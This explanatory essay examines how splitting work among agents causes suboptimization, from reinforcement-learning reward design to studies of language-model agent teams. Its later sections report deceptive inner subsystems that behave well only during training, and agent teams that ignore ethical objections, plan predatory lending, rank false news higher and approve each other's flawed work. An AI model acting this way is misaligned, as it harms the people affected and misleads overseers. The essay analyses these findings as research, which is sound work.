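Researchers have recently had language models play the beer game, in some cases to test how well they manage stocks. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, built a specialized model that looks up supply-chain knowledge before it answers, and they report that it reached expert level in beer game tests. Others use models as stand-ins for people, a role that a model would fill poorly if it played too well. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the players different levels of reasoning, which an experimenter cannot do reliably with human players. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* repeats Croson and Donohue's experiment on shared stock information with 11 simulated teams.

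In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of performance. They put a separate copy of a model in each of the four roles and ran the 25-week game 30 times with the same customer demand. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 classes.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation as % of average | Highest cost in 30 games |
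|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Without help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent lower than the student teams', and Qwen-3 4B had costs 77 per cent lower. (These figures imply two different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900, so at least one of the percentages is approximate.) GPT-4o mini, an older model, had costs about twice as high as the students'. With the best combination of changes, the savings reached 80 per cent.

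Students are a weak standard, however, because the costs of Sterman's teams were ten times those of a simple ordering rule. If the Georgia Tech teams did as badly, a saving of 80 per cent would still leave the models' costs at about twice the rule's.

Long and colleagues tried several changes that do not require training.

| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick 17B | Qwen-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
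| Limit on each player's spending | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% or −22% |
| All players see current customer demand | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |

The spending limit prevents a player who has run out of stock from placing an enormous order, and it cut Qwen-3 4B's highest cost by 45 per cent. But the researchers set it at twice total customer demand, which a real firm would not know in advance. They acknowledge that a limit is harder to choose when demand is uncertain.

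More information sometimes made the results worse. Giving GPT-4o mini five weeks of demand history with an analysis cut its costs by 69 per cent, but the newer models did worse with this than with current demand alone. Telling the players about stocks and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. A more precise statement of the goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44 per cent but made almost no difference to the newer models.

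The models' orders varied from game to game, and the variation grew at each stage up the chain, even when customers bought 4 cases every week. Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 attempts per order did not reduce the variation, as it should have if the variation were only random noise. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. The models overreact to shortages and fail to account for goods on order, much as Sterman's players did.

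Training worked better when the four roles learned together. The researchers had one model play all four roles in many simulated games with random demand, then adjusted it to favour orders that led to lower costs than the same role's orders in other games. This reduced Qwen's average cost from 1,585 to 952. When they trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the four models did worse as a team than with no training.

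The experiment by Long and colleagues does not establish their view that this was a failure of local objectives. They tried several ways of scoring orders in the shared training, and the best one, which produced the 952, also judged each order by the later costs of the role that placed it. The successful and unsuccessful versions therefore both used local costs. The difference was that the roles in the successful version shared one model, so what it learned in one role also changed how it played the other three.

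## Software agents with separate rewards, 1998 to 2019

The training that improved Qwen's results in the beer game is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward over time. Many methods learn a Q-value for each action in each state. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

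A reward is a criterion, just as a division's profit target is. From the late 1990s, researchers who split a task between several learning programs had to choose a reward for each program, and they encountered suboptimization again.

### Leaving a room by the wrong door

Long tasks are slow to learn because the agent has to connect a reward with actions it took many steps earlier. A programmer can speed up learning by dividing the task into subtasks. Thomas Dietterich presented one such method, MAXQ, in 1998 and described it fully in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000). In MAXQ, the programmer specifies when each subtask ends and can add a reward or penalty for each way of ending it.

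Dietterich distinguished two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of any policy that fits the programmer's division of the task. It is recursively optimal if its policy for each subtask is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two exits and then reach a goal outside, and every step costs 1.

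| Exit | Steps to the exit | Steps from the exit to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Farther | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If one subtask is to leave the room and its reward counts only the steps inside, the robot learns to use the nearer exit. A second subtask then takes it to the goal by the shortest route. The robot solves both subtasks perfectly, so its policy is recursively optimal, but it takes 10 steps instead of 7. The steps left after the exit are an external effect of the first subtask on the second.

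The programmer can correct this by giving the first subtask a penalty of 8 for using the nearer exit and 3 for using the farther one. The subtask then compares totals of 10 and 7 and correctly chooses the farther exit. Clark and Scarf's penalty for failing to fill an order serves the same purpose in a supply chain. But Dietterich pointed out that a programmer who sets these penalties is in effect guessing part of the solution to the whole problem.

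Dean and Lin had proposed in 1995 that the program could improve the guesses itself. It solves the subtasks with rough values for the exits, recalculates those values from the result, and repeats. Dietterich reports that they proved this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repetition may take as long as solving the undivided task.

He preferred to accept recursive optimality in many cases because it makes subtasks reusable. A routine that finds the nearest exit works wherever the goal is. A routine that finds the best exit has to know the goal's location, so it has more situations to learn. In one maze, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than ordinary Q-learning on the undivided task. (It also had to store more than three times as many values, and Dietterich was sure that a policy he had written by hand was better than the best recursively optimal one.)

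A carelessly defined subtask can do worse than waste a few steps. Dietterich imagined a robot that can also walk back into the first room. If the programmer defines the second room's subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, the quickest way to finish is often to go back through the door it just used. The robot then walks back and forth between the rooms forever, completing a subtask each time.

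Later researchers looked for ways to keep the benefits of subtasks without having the program choose the wrong door. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006) showed that a program can often compute the value of each exit from values it has learned at higher levels of the task, which takes much less storage than recording every later consequence separately. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a MAXQ designer can also get hierarchical optimality where it matters by passing the relevant facts to a subtask, such as the location of the goal in the example.

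### Adding up the subagents' values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) considers a single agent in which several subagents influence every action, unlike Dietterich's method, in which one subtask follows another. Each subagent has its own reward and learns its own Q-values. At each step, it reports a value for every possible action to an arbiter, which adds the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

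An arbiter can make better choices if subagents report how much they value each action than if they only recommend one. Suppose one subagent gets 10 if a robot turns left, 9 if it goes straight and 0 if it turns right, while another gets 10 for right, 9 for straight and 0 for left. The first recommends left and the second recommends right, but their values add up to 18 for going straight and 10 for either turn. Adding the values makes sense only if the subagents measure their rewards in the same units, as divisions do when they report profits in dollars.

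Russell and Zimdars found that choosing actions by the sum of the subagents' value estimates leads to the best policy for the whole if the subagents learn with Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. A subagent that uses Q-learning values its next situation as if it could choose the next action itself, while one that uses Sarsa bases that value on the action the arbiter actually takes.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this difference is disastrous. An agent can wait, pursue the first subagent's goal or pursue the second's, and its task ends when it reaches either goal. In the version below, each goal is worth 10, and a reward loses 10 per cent of its value for each step of delay.

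| Action | First subagent's report | Second subagent's report | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Pursue the first goal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pursue the second goal | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both subagents report 9 for waiting because each assumes that the agent will pursue that subagent's goal at the next step. The reports sum to 18, so the arbiter waits. The reports are the same at every later step, so it keeps waiting and never earns anything. If the reports reflected what the arbiter would really do next, such as pursuing the first goal, waiting would be worth 9 to the first subagent and nothing to the second. The sum would be 9, and the arbiter would act at once.

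In general, the sum of what each subagent could get if it were in charge is at least as large as the most they can get together, and it is larger whenever they disagree about what to do. The agent waits like the donkey in the old story that starves because it cannot choose between food and water, except that the agent waits even when its options are not equally good, such as when the second goal is worth 8 instead of 10. Choosing at random between tied goals would not help, because waiting has the highest sum.

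Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man with one subagent for each place where a fruit might be. When each subagent assumed it would be in control and gave later rewards a lot of weight, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came near. It played almost perfectly when the subagents gave later rewards much less weight, but small random errors in the rewards then kept it from detecting distant fruit. Subagents that predicted the arbiter's choices also played almost perfectly and could handle far more random error.

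Each faulty report is correct on the assumption that the subagent making it will be in charge, so rewarding subagents for truthfulness would not improve the reports. Laroche and colleagues proved that having subagents predict the arbiter's choices leads to the best policy if every subagent sees the whole situation. Meeting this condition gives up much of the appeal of subagents, which is that each can ignore most of the situation. With partial views, Laroche and colleagues could no longer prove that learning would converge, although it always did in their experiments.

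### Rewarding each agent for its effect on the total

Often there is no arbiter, and many agents act at the same time. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA asked what rewards would make such agents serve a common goal without anyone directing them.

Suppose each user of a network link gets a benefit of 10 − n when n users are on it, and anyone who stays off gets nothing. Users who consider only their own benefit keep joining until there are nine, because a tenth would gain nothing by joining. Each of the nine gets 1, for a total of 9. The total benefit, n(10 − n), is highest when five users join, at 25.

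| Users | Benefit to each | Total | What the last user adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

If the designer rewards each user with the last column instead of its own benefit, a fifth user gains 1 by joining and a sixth would lose 1, so entry stops at five. This is a difference reward. If G is the result of the whole system, z is what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is the same with agent i absent or taking a default action, the reward of agent i is

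Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

For the link, this reward is n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n), or 11 − 2n. This equals (10 − n) − (n − 1), which is the user's own benefit minus its external effect, a loss of 1 for each of the n − 1 other users.

The second term of Dᵢ does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's action changes its reward and the system's result by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called such rewards factored. They named their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

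A reward equal to the whole system's result is also factored, but agents learn slowly from it. If the results of 100 agents each vary independently by about 10 from day to day, the total varies by about 100, and an agent that improves its own result by 5 can hardly detect the change in the total. A difference reward subtracts the other 99 results, leaving only the agent's own variation of about 10.

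A difference reward can also reduce the information an agent needs. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, observed that rewarding routers for a large network's total performance requires telling each router the traffic across the entire network at every step. With a difference reward, any part of the network that a router does not affect cancels out in the subtraction.

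Wolpert and Tumer also considered subtracting the average result over all the actions an agent might have taken, instead of the result without the agent. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, agents learn even better from this reward, but it is harder to calculate.

A difference reward guides each agent's choice separately, so it cannot coordinate the joint change needed to leave a person-by-person optimum. The two units that exchange files in an old format would keep using it, because a unit that switched alone would lower its own difference reward by as much as it lowered the total.

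Difference rewards can also be hard to calculate, because nobody observes what would have happened without the agent. A formula gives the answer for the link, but in a complicated system the designer needs a good model or has to run the system again without the agent. Sunehag and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, objected that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state. Some designers of language-model systems have since trained a model to supply local rewards instead. Difference rewards have remained in use, however. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes them as equivalent to rewarding players in a game for their marginal contribution, and as a common way to divide credit for a shared result among learning agents.

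### The same logic as the Groves scheme

A Groves scheme pays a division its own result plus the other divisions' reported results, minus an amount it cannot influence. If G is the sum of everyone's results, a difference reward has the same form, with G(z₋ᵢ) as the amount the agent cannot influence. This comparison is an inference from the two formulas. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule for software agents that a reward is factored if it equals the system's result minus any term that does not depend on the agent's own action.

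Difference rewards and the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the best-known Groves scheme, differ in what they subtract. *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (2013) explains that VCG compares the others' results with the best they could achieve if the agent were absent and they planned again. Suppose five users on the link earn a total of 25 and others are waiting to join. A difference reward holds everyone else's action fixed, so without one user the total would be 24, and that user's reward is 1. Under VCG, someone else would take the free place, so the others could still earn 25 and the user's net gain is 0.

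Groves wanted honest reports for head office to act on, whereas Wolpert and Tumer's agents make the decisions themselves and the designer measures the result. Head office also has to find the money for its rewards. A reward for software is only a number, so it doesn't matter if the agents' rewards add up to more or less than the system earned.

More recent work uses actual payments again. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys the use of VCG payments to charge learning agents for the harm they cause each other. AIhub's *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a "society" of simple agents that trade with one another, and an incentive mechanism that the researchers proved optimal for the society's collective objective.

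### Matching individual choices to the joint choice

By the late 2010s, many researchers trained a group of agents together and then let each act alone on what it could observe. During training, a central program has access to all the information and can learn the value of every combination of actions. Afterwards, each agent chooses actions using its own individual values. Researchers usually require these values to satisfy individual–global maximization, which means that if each agent takes its highest-valued action, the resulting combination also has the highest joint value.

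Value-decomposition networks, the method of Sunehag and colleagues, make the joint value the sum of the individual values, so the actions that maximize each agent's own value also maximize the team's. The method learns the individual values from the team's reward alone, whereas Russell and Zimdars had needed a separate reward for each subagent. QMIX, which followed in 2018, allows any formula in which the joint value never falls when an individual value rises. The same condition lets separate departments optimize independently.

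Many tasks do not satisfy this condition. In the following made-up game, two agents each choose A, B or C.

| | Agent two chooses A | Agent two chooses B | Agent two chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one chooses A | 6 | −9 | −9 |
| Agent one chooses B | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent one chooses C | −9 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents try all the actions equally often, A yields −4 on average, and B and C each yield −3. An agent whose values reflect these averages avoids A, and the team gets 0 instead of 6. QMIX cannot represent the game correctly either, because its fixed individual values always rank A and B in the same order, while A is better than B when the other agent chooses A and worse when it chooses B.

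In *QTRAN*, Son and colleagues (2019) tested methods on a game in which each agent has three actions and both should choose A. With value-decomposition networks, one agent chose C and the other B. Their own method, also called QTRAN, found the best combination. It learns the joint values separately from the individual ones. Apart from a correction term, the individual values must sum to the joint value only at the best combination, and elsewhere their sum must not be lower than the joint value. In the made-up game, each agent could value A at 3 and the other actions at 0. The sum is then 6 when both choose A, which is correct. When only one does, the sum is 3, far from the true −9, but the error is harmless because both agents still prefer A.

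A method that can represent more games does not always learn them better. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that QTRAN beats the two earlier methods on some tasks but more recent methods often outperform it. Researchers still use these ideas. *WebCQ* (2026) applies QTRAN to agents that test websites together, and *ICMAPE* (2026) assumes QMIX's condition for agents that explore together.

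No set of individual values can make up for information an agent lacks. In Marschak's team of two salesmen, the best joint decision about a low offer depends on the other salesman's offer, so a salesman who sees only his own offer cannot always make that decision.

### Subsystems that work against the whole agent

All these methods assume that the designer knows what the parts are and can measure how well the whole is doing. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) asked what could go wrong if these assumptions fail inside one very capable agent. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They used the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of building an agent whose parts do not work against each other.

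An agent with a large goal may create a subagent with a smaller one, such as making money. If the subagent has no other goal, it may propose plans that make more money by ruining what the money was for. Similarly, a subagent that designs stairs for a house-building agent should make them fit the house. But if it has to consider everything about the house, it repeats the first agent's work, and dividing the task has saved nothing. Dietterich's exit routine has the same trade-off, since it chooses the right door only if it knows more about the task outside the room.

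Demski and Garrabrant also worried about how the whole agent checks its parts. It may ask for a subsystem that does a task and get one that is good at appearing to do it. In their deliberately crude example, one subsystem forms beliefs about the world, and another acts and judges its success by those beliefs. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the first, it may do best by deceiving the first. Difference rewards have the same weakness, because an agent that finds a way to raise the measured total gets the reward whether or not the real result improves.

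In "Embedded Agency" (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant suggested that alignment might not be very difficult for subsystems that people design entirely or that an agent creates deliberately, but they were more concerned about subsystems that nobody intended. Machine learning searches through many possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to reach a goal. That goal only has to produce good scores during training. A search for something that makes pizza might find a program whose goal is to knead dough and chop ingredients, which works well until kneading and chopping no longer help to make pizza. A sufficiently capable program might work out that it is in training and perform well only until training ends.

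Testing cannot always show that a program will never fail catastrophically. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should print only ones, where a single zero is a catastrophe. Some print ones for an extremely long time before their first zero. The longest such delay among programs of a given length grows faster than any function of that length that a computer can calculate, so no computable rule for how long to test is sufficient for every program.

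*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of open problems and reports no experiments, so it does not show how often such subsystems arise. Its argument about testing also assumes that nobody can understand the program's code, so it is weaker for subagents whose instructions, messages and work a designer can read.

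## What happens when language-model agents split a task, 2023 to 2026

A language model writes text in response to text. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and feeding it the results until it finishes a task. Since 2023 they have combined agents into teams. ChatDev, an early example, assigned its agents different roles in a software company and passed the work from one to the next.

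Usually, a coordinating agent divides the task, writes instructions for several subagents, and merges their results. Each subagent has its own context, the text the model can take into account. It sees its instructions and the results of its own tools, but not the original request or the other subagents' work unless another agent passes them on. The subagents can work at the same time and none has to read everything, but each depends on the coordinator to tell it what matters.

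Suppose a user wants a trip to Rome for under $1,000, with a hotel that a wheelchair user can enter. The coordinator asks one subagent to find flights and another to find a hotel. A flight that lands long after the hotel's reception closes makes the plan worse, but a cheap, central hotel with steps at the door makes it fail one of the user's requirements. A rating based on price and location would not reflect the steps, and might even be higher because of them.

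The hotel subagent could make this mistake for different reasons. Its instructions may have left out the wheelchair, which is a lack of information. They may have mentioned the wheelchair but asked for the cheapest hotel, so the subagent ranked hotels by price, which is suboptimization. Or the subagent may have looked for a hotel without steps and misread a web page, which is plain error. Passing on the full request prevents the lack of information, but it does not help a subagent that is judged on price or one that misreads a page.

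### Where division helps and hurts

Researchers have compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Every arrangement had the same computing budget, so a team could not score higher just by using more computation. The table shows how far the teams' success rates were above or below a single agent's.

| Task | Worst team structure | Best team structure |
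|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On average, the teams did about as well as single agents. Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are nearly separable. One agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stones and crafts the wall. The teams had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents had the right criterion and all the facts they needed, but dividing the task was a mistake, and their messages used up computing that the work needed.

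| Structure | Extra turns of reasoning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, answers simply joined together | +58% | 37.0% |
| Agents debating as equals | +263% | 47.7% |
| Coordinator directing subagents | +285% | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, with subagents also talking to each other | +515% | 45.2% |

The researchers also estimated that errors grow about 17-fold when agents work separately and about 4-fold under a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not wrong answers. Separate agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks, only 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent for single agents. The researchers used one figure per structure for all six sets of tasks, so the effect of error growth is hard to separate from the effects of a structure's other features. In their statistical model, error growth had no significant effect of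 its own (p = 0.66).

There was better evidence that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point estimated at a single-agent success rate of about 45 per cent. Command-line tasks were an exception. Single agents solved only 34 per cent of them, but adding a coordinator made the result worse.

### Gains from parallel work

Teams of agents can appear much better than single agents when they use more computing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a lead agent with parallel subagents scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. But its teams typically used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while its single agents used about 4 times as much. The gain therefore reflects both the division of work and nearly four times the computing.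 Users may still be willing to pay for the extra computing when the question is valuable enough.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and inside those directories both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The team benefited considerably from being free to choose where to search. The task was also easy to share, since an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the other agents' work.

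There is also some evidence that teams do better when they organize themselves. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of coordinating agents in about 25,000 runs. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 for quality, 14 per cent higher than the coordinator arrangement's 0.767. The gain was about 12 per cent with each of two other models.

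However, agents that chose everything for themselves at the same time did worst, scoring 0.503 in a smaller trial, against 0.640 with a coordinator and 0.724 in the fixed order. Much like Marschak's two salesmen, who could not compare their offers, the agents could not see what the others were doing, so they duplicated roles. When Dochkina let agents choose roles without the fixed order, the quality of work by GLM-5, a weaker model, fell by 10 per cent, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 3.5 per cent.

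These results compare teams with other teams, not with a single agent. The last agent in the fixed order sees everything that came before, so the arrangement loses much of the separation that defines a divided task. A language model did the scoring, based on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical use. The scores are little evidence of whether the teams kept to constraints.

### Agents that share code

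Programming is harder to divide than searching for flaws because one agent's change can break another's. *CooperBench* (2026), a set of more than 600 programming tasks, gives two agents different features to add to the same software. On average, their success rate was about 30 per cent lower than when one agent built both features. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke their commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. Both had the goal of making the combined program work, so most of these failures come from missing information or error. For example, an agent that rewrites a function after promising to leave it alone has made an error, because it already had the relevant information.

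In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described giving many agents equal status and letting them choose tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they waited for each other to release the file. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them, and reported that this solved most of these problems.

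The agents seem to have suboptimized when they avoided hard work. An agent that counts a finished change as success does best by choosing an easy one, much as Thaler's executives turned down risky projects that their chief executive wanted. But Cursor gave a developer's account, not a controlled test, and the agents may just have assumed that others would take the hard parts.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes another obstacle, which sixteen agents met while writing a compiler. They made good progress while there were many separate tests to pass. But compiling the Linux kernel was one enormous task, so they all met the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini made the task separable again by having an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for faults in different files.

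Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, two of the older models, but completed few of them because the proposals conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference, which weakens the case that Cursor's hierarchy would help everywhere. All the games were bad, which Anthropic attributed to the models' poor taste.

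Cemri and colleagues (2025) read records of about 150 runs for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted such problems into 14 kinds in three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification and design | ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification |
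| Verification | stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

The taxonomy records where a run went wrong, but not always why. Withheld information leaves another agent without a fact it needs, and repeated steps are simply errors. An agent that ignores another's input may have misread it, or its instructions may have made the input irrelevant to its own job. Only the second case is suboptimization, but the two can look the same in a transcript.

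### A consultancy that drops its scruples

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, directly studied lost constraints. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams, and tested five models in all. In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy advises a client who could earn more by harming someone. These situations come from enforcement actions by US federal agencies. The agents in a team have roles such as research director or web-search intern and email each other, and a communications director writes the final proposal.

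In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among coding agents. One team builds a system that recommends news articles, where false stories tend to attract more views. The other writes a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

Seven language models scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics, basing the ethics score on principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. For the two programming tasks, Shen and colleagues instead ran the finished programs on new data. They measured views and false stories in one task, and cost and missed cases of sepsis in the other.

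With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics in both settings. In one consultancy task, the client was a bank that earned most from poorer customers who kept refinancing their loans. Shen, Zhu and colleagues report the average scores for this task in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a shorter account of the same work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. The team proposed finding the customers by postcode and offering them automatic refinancing, with paperwork to defend the plan against regulators.

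Over the ten consultancy tasks, the single agent led by 2.92 points on the 7-point ethics scale. Some of this lead came from refusals, which score very high for ethics and were more common with single agents. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the lead was still 2.27 points.

To check the language-model judges, people recruited from an online panel also rated 74 proposals. They did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what the plan would do, regardless of its tone. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models for the same proposals. The gap was smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so the check cannot show how much people would agree with each other.

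The business scores for the consultancy are weaker evidence because the judges had instructions to mark down any proposal that turned to a more ethical problem than the one the client had raised, and to favour aggressive timetables. A consultant with scruples would almost automatically lose business points. The programming tasks don't have this flaw, and the differences there were smaller.

### Results by model

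The next table shows the difference between a team's average score and a single agent's, on the 0-to-1 scale, for Opus 4.1 and for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later.

| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis policy | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | about the same | about the same |

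Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. In the news task, both its single agents and its teams recommended fewer false stories than before, but the teams remained just as far behind the single agents. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training for agents explains the improvement, since Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 for safe behaviour in tasks involving email, but the two models may differ in many other ways.

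The researchers tested the other three models only in the consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ethics gap similar to Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so its score had little room to fall when it worked in a team. GPT-5 mini got better business results alone than in a team, because the team's agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly. These were simple errors, and they show that a team must be fairly competent before its division of labour can cause this kind of harm.

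### How far the transcripts explain the gap

In the consultancy transcripts, agents that considered the whole problem raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, kept working. Some of these ignored emails from the agents that objected and then stopped writing to them, so the director who put the proposal together heard mostly from agents that were willing to help. Others kept the harmful plan and added cautious language to it.

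An agent that never received the objection lacked information, but one that read it and continued with its revenue forecast is a clearer case of suboptimization, because its task did not take the borrowers into account. McKean's delivery department, which ran its own trucks at the expense of other departments, had the same kind of fault in its criterion. The comparison holds only if the overall goal includes avoiding harm to borrowers. Anthropic, which trained the model, has that goal, but the client may not.

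In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the team's documentation that the system would minimize misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were likely to be false. Of the team's top 50 articles, 88 per cent were false, against 20 per cent for the single agent. Both exceeded the 5 per cent limit in the instructions. The team's selection drew 4.1 million views and the single agent's drew 2.7 million. The ranking rule would make sense in a tool that passes suspicious articles to human moderators, so the agent may have misunderstood what its part was for. If so, the failure came from missing information rather than from pursuing views.

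Reviews did not reliably catch such mistakes. A coding agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a method that increased it and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself and had the information it needed to object, but it mistakenly approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and accept the work. Shen and colleagues studied only ordinary reviews within the team and left dedicated monitors and organization-wide limits to future work, so their results do not show how well a review designed to protect constraints would perform.

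A transcript can show that a team dropped a constraint, but not that the same team would have kept it if the work had been organized differently. On the sepsis task, part of the gap in ethics scores may have another explanation, which is that the teams worked harder on the problem. Single agents mostly wrote simple prompts that led to treating every patient. This misses no cases, so they scored almost perfectly for ethics, but they hardly tried to control costs. The teams tried more methods and found ways to treat patients selectively, but missed some cases.

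Shen and colleagues also tested 90 structures for the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents. Structure made little difference, and the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered much more. But all 90 were teams, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dividing the work. A more direct test would keep the division and give every subagent the full request with its constraints. Missing information would be the main cause if the gap closed, while the agents' narrow jobs or their carelessness would be more likely if it remained. The results for Opus 4.5 already show that division alone is not enough to produce a large gap in the consultancy.

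### One agent with the decisive fact

Anthropic has since tested newer models on a related problem, though without scoring ethics. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, while facts that are each known to only one agent favour the right one. They discuss the choice and then vote. A single agent given all the facts is right nearly every time.

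Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases. Groups running the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts misled them. Suboptimization cannot explain the result, since the agents had the same goal and could talk freely. Information was scattered among the members from the start, and they then failed to mention what they knew or gave way to the majority. Human groups often fail in the same way.

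This makes the consultancy transcripts more believable, because a group that often overlooks one member's decisive fact about a job candidate could just as easily overlook one member's objection to a loan. It also suggests that a better model can recover much of the loss without changing the team's structure.

### Agents with conflicting orders

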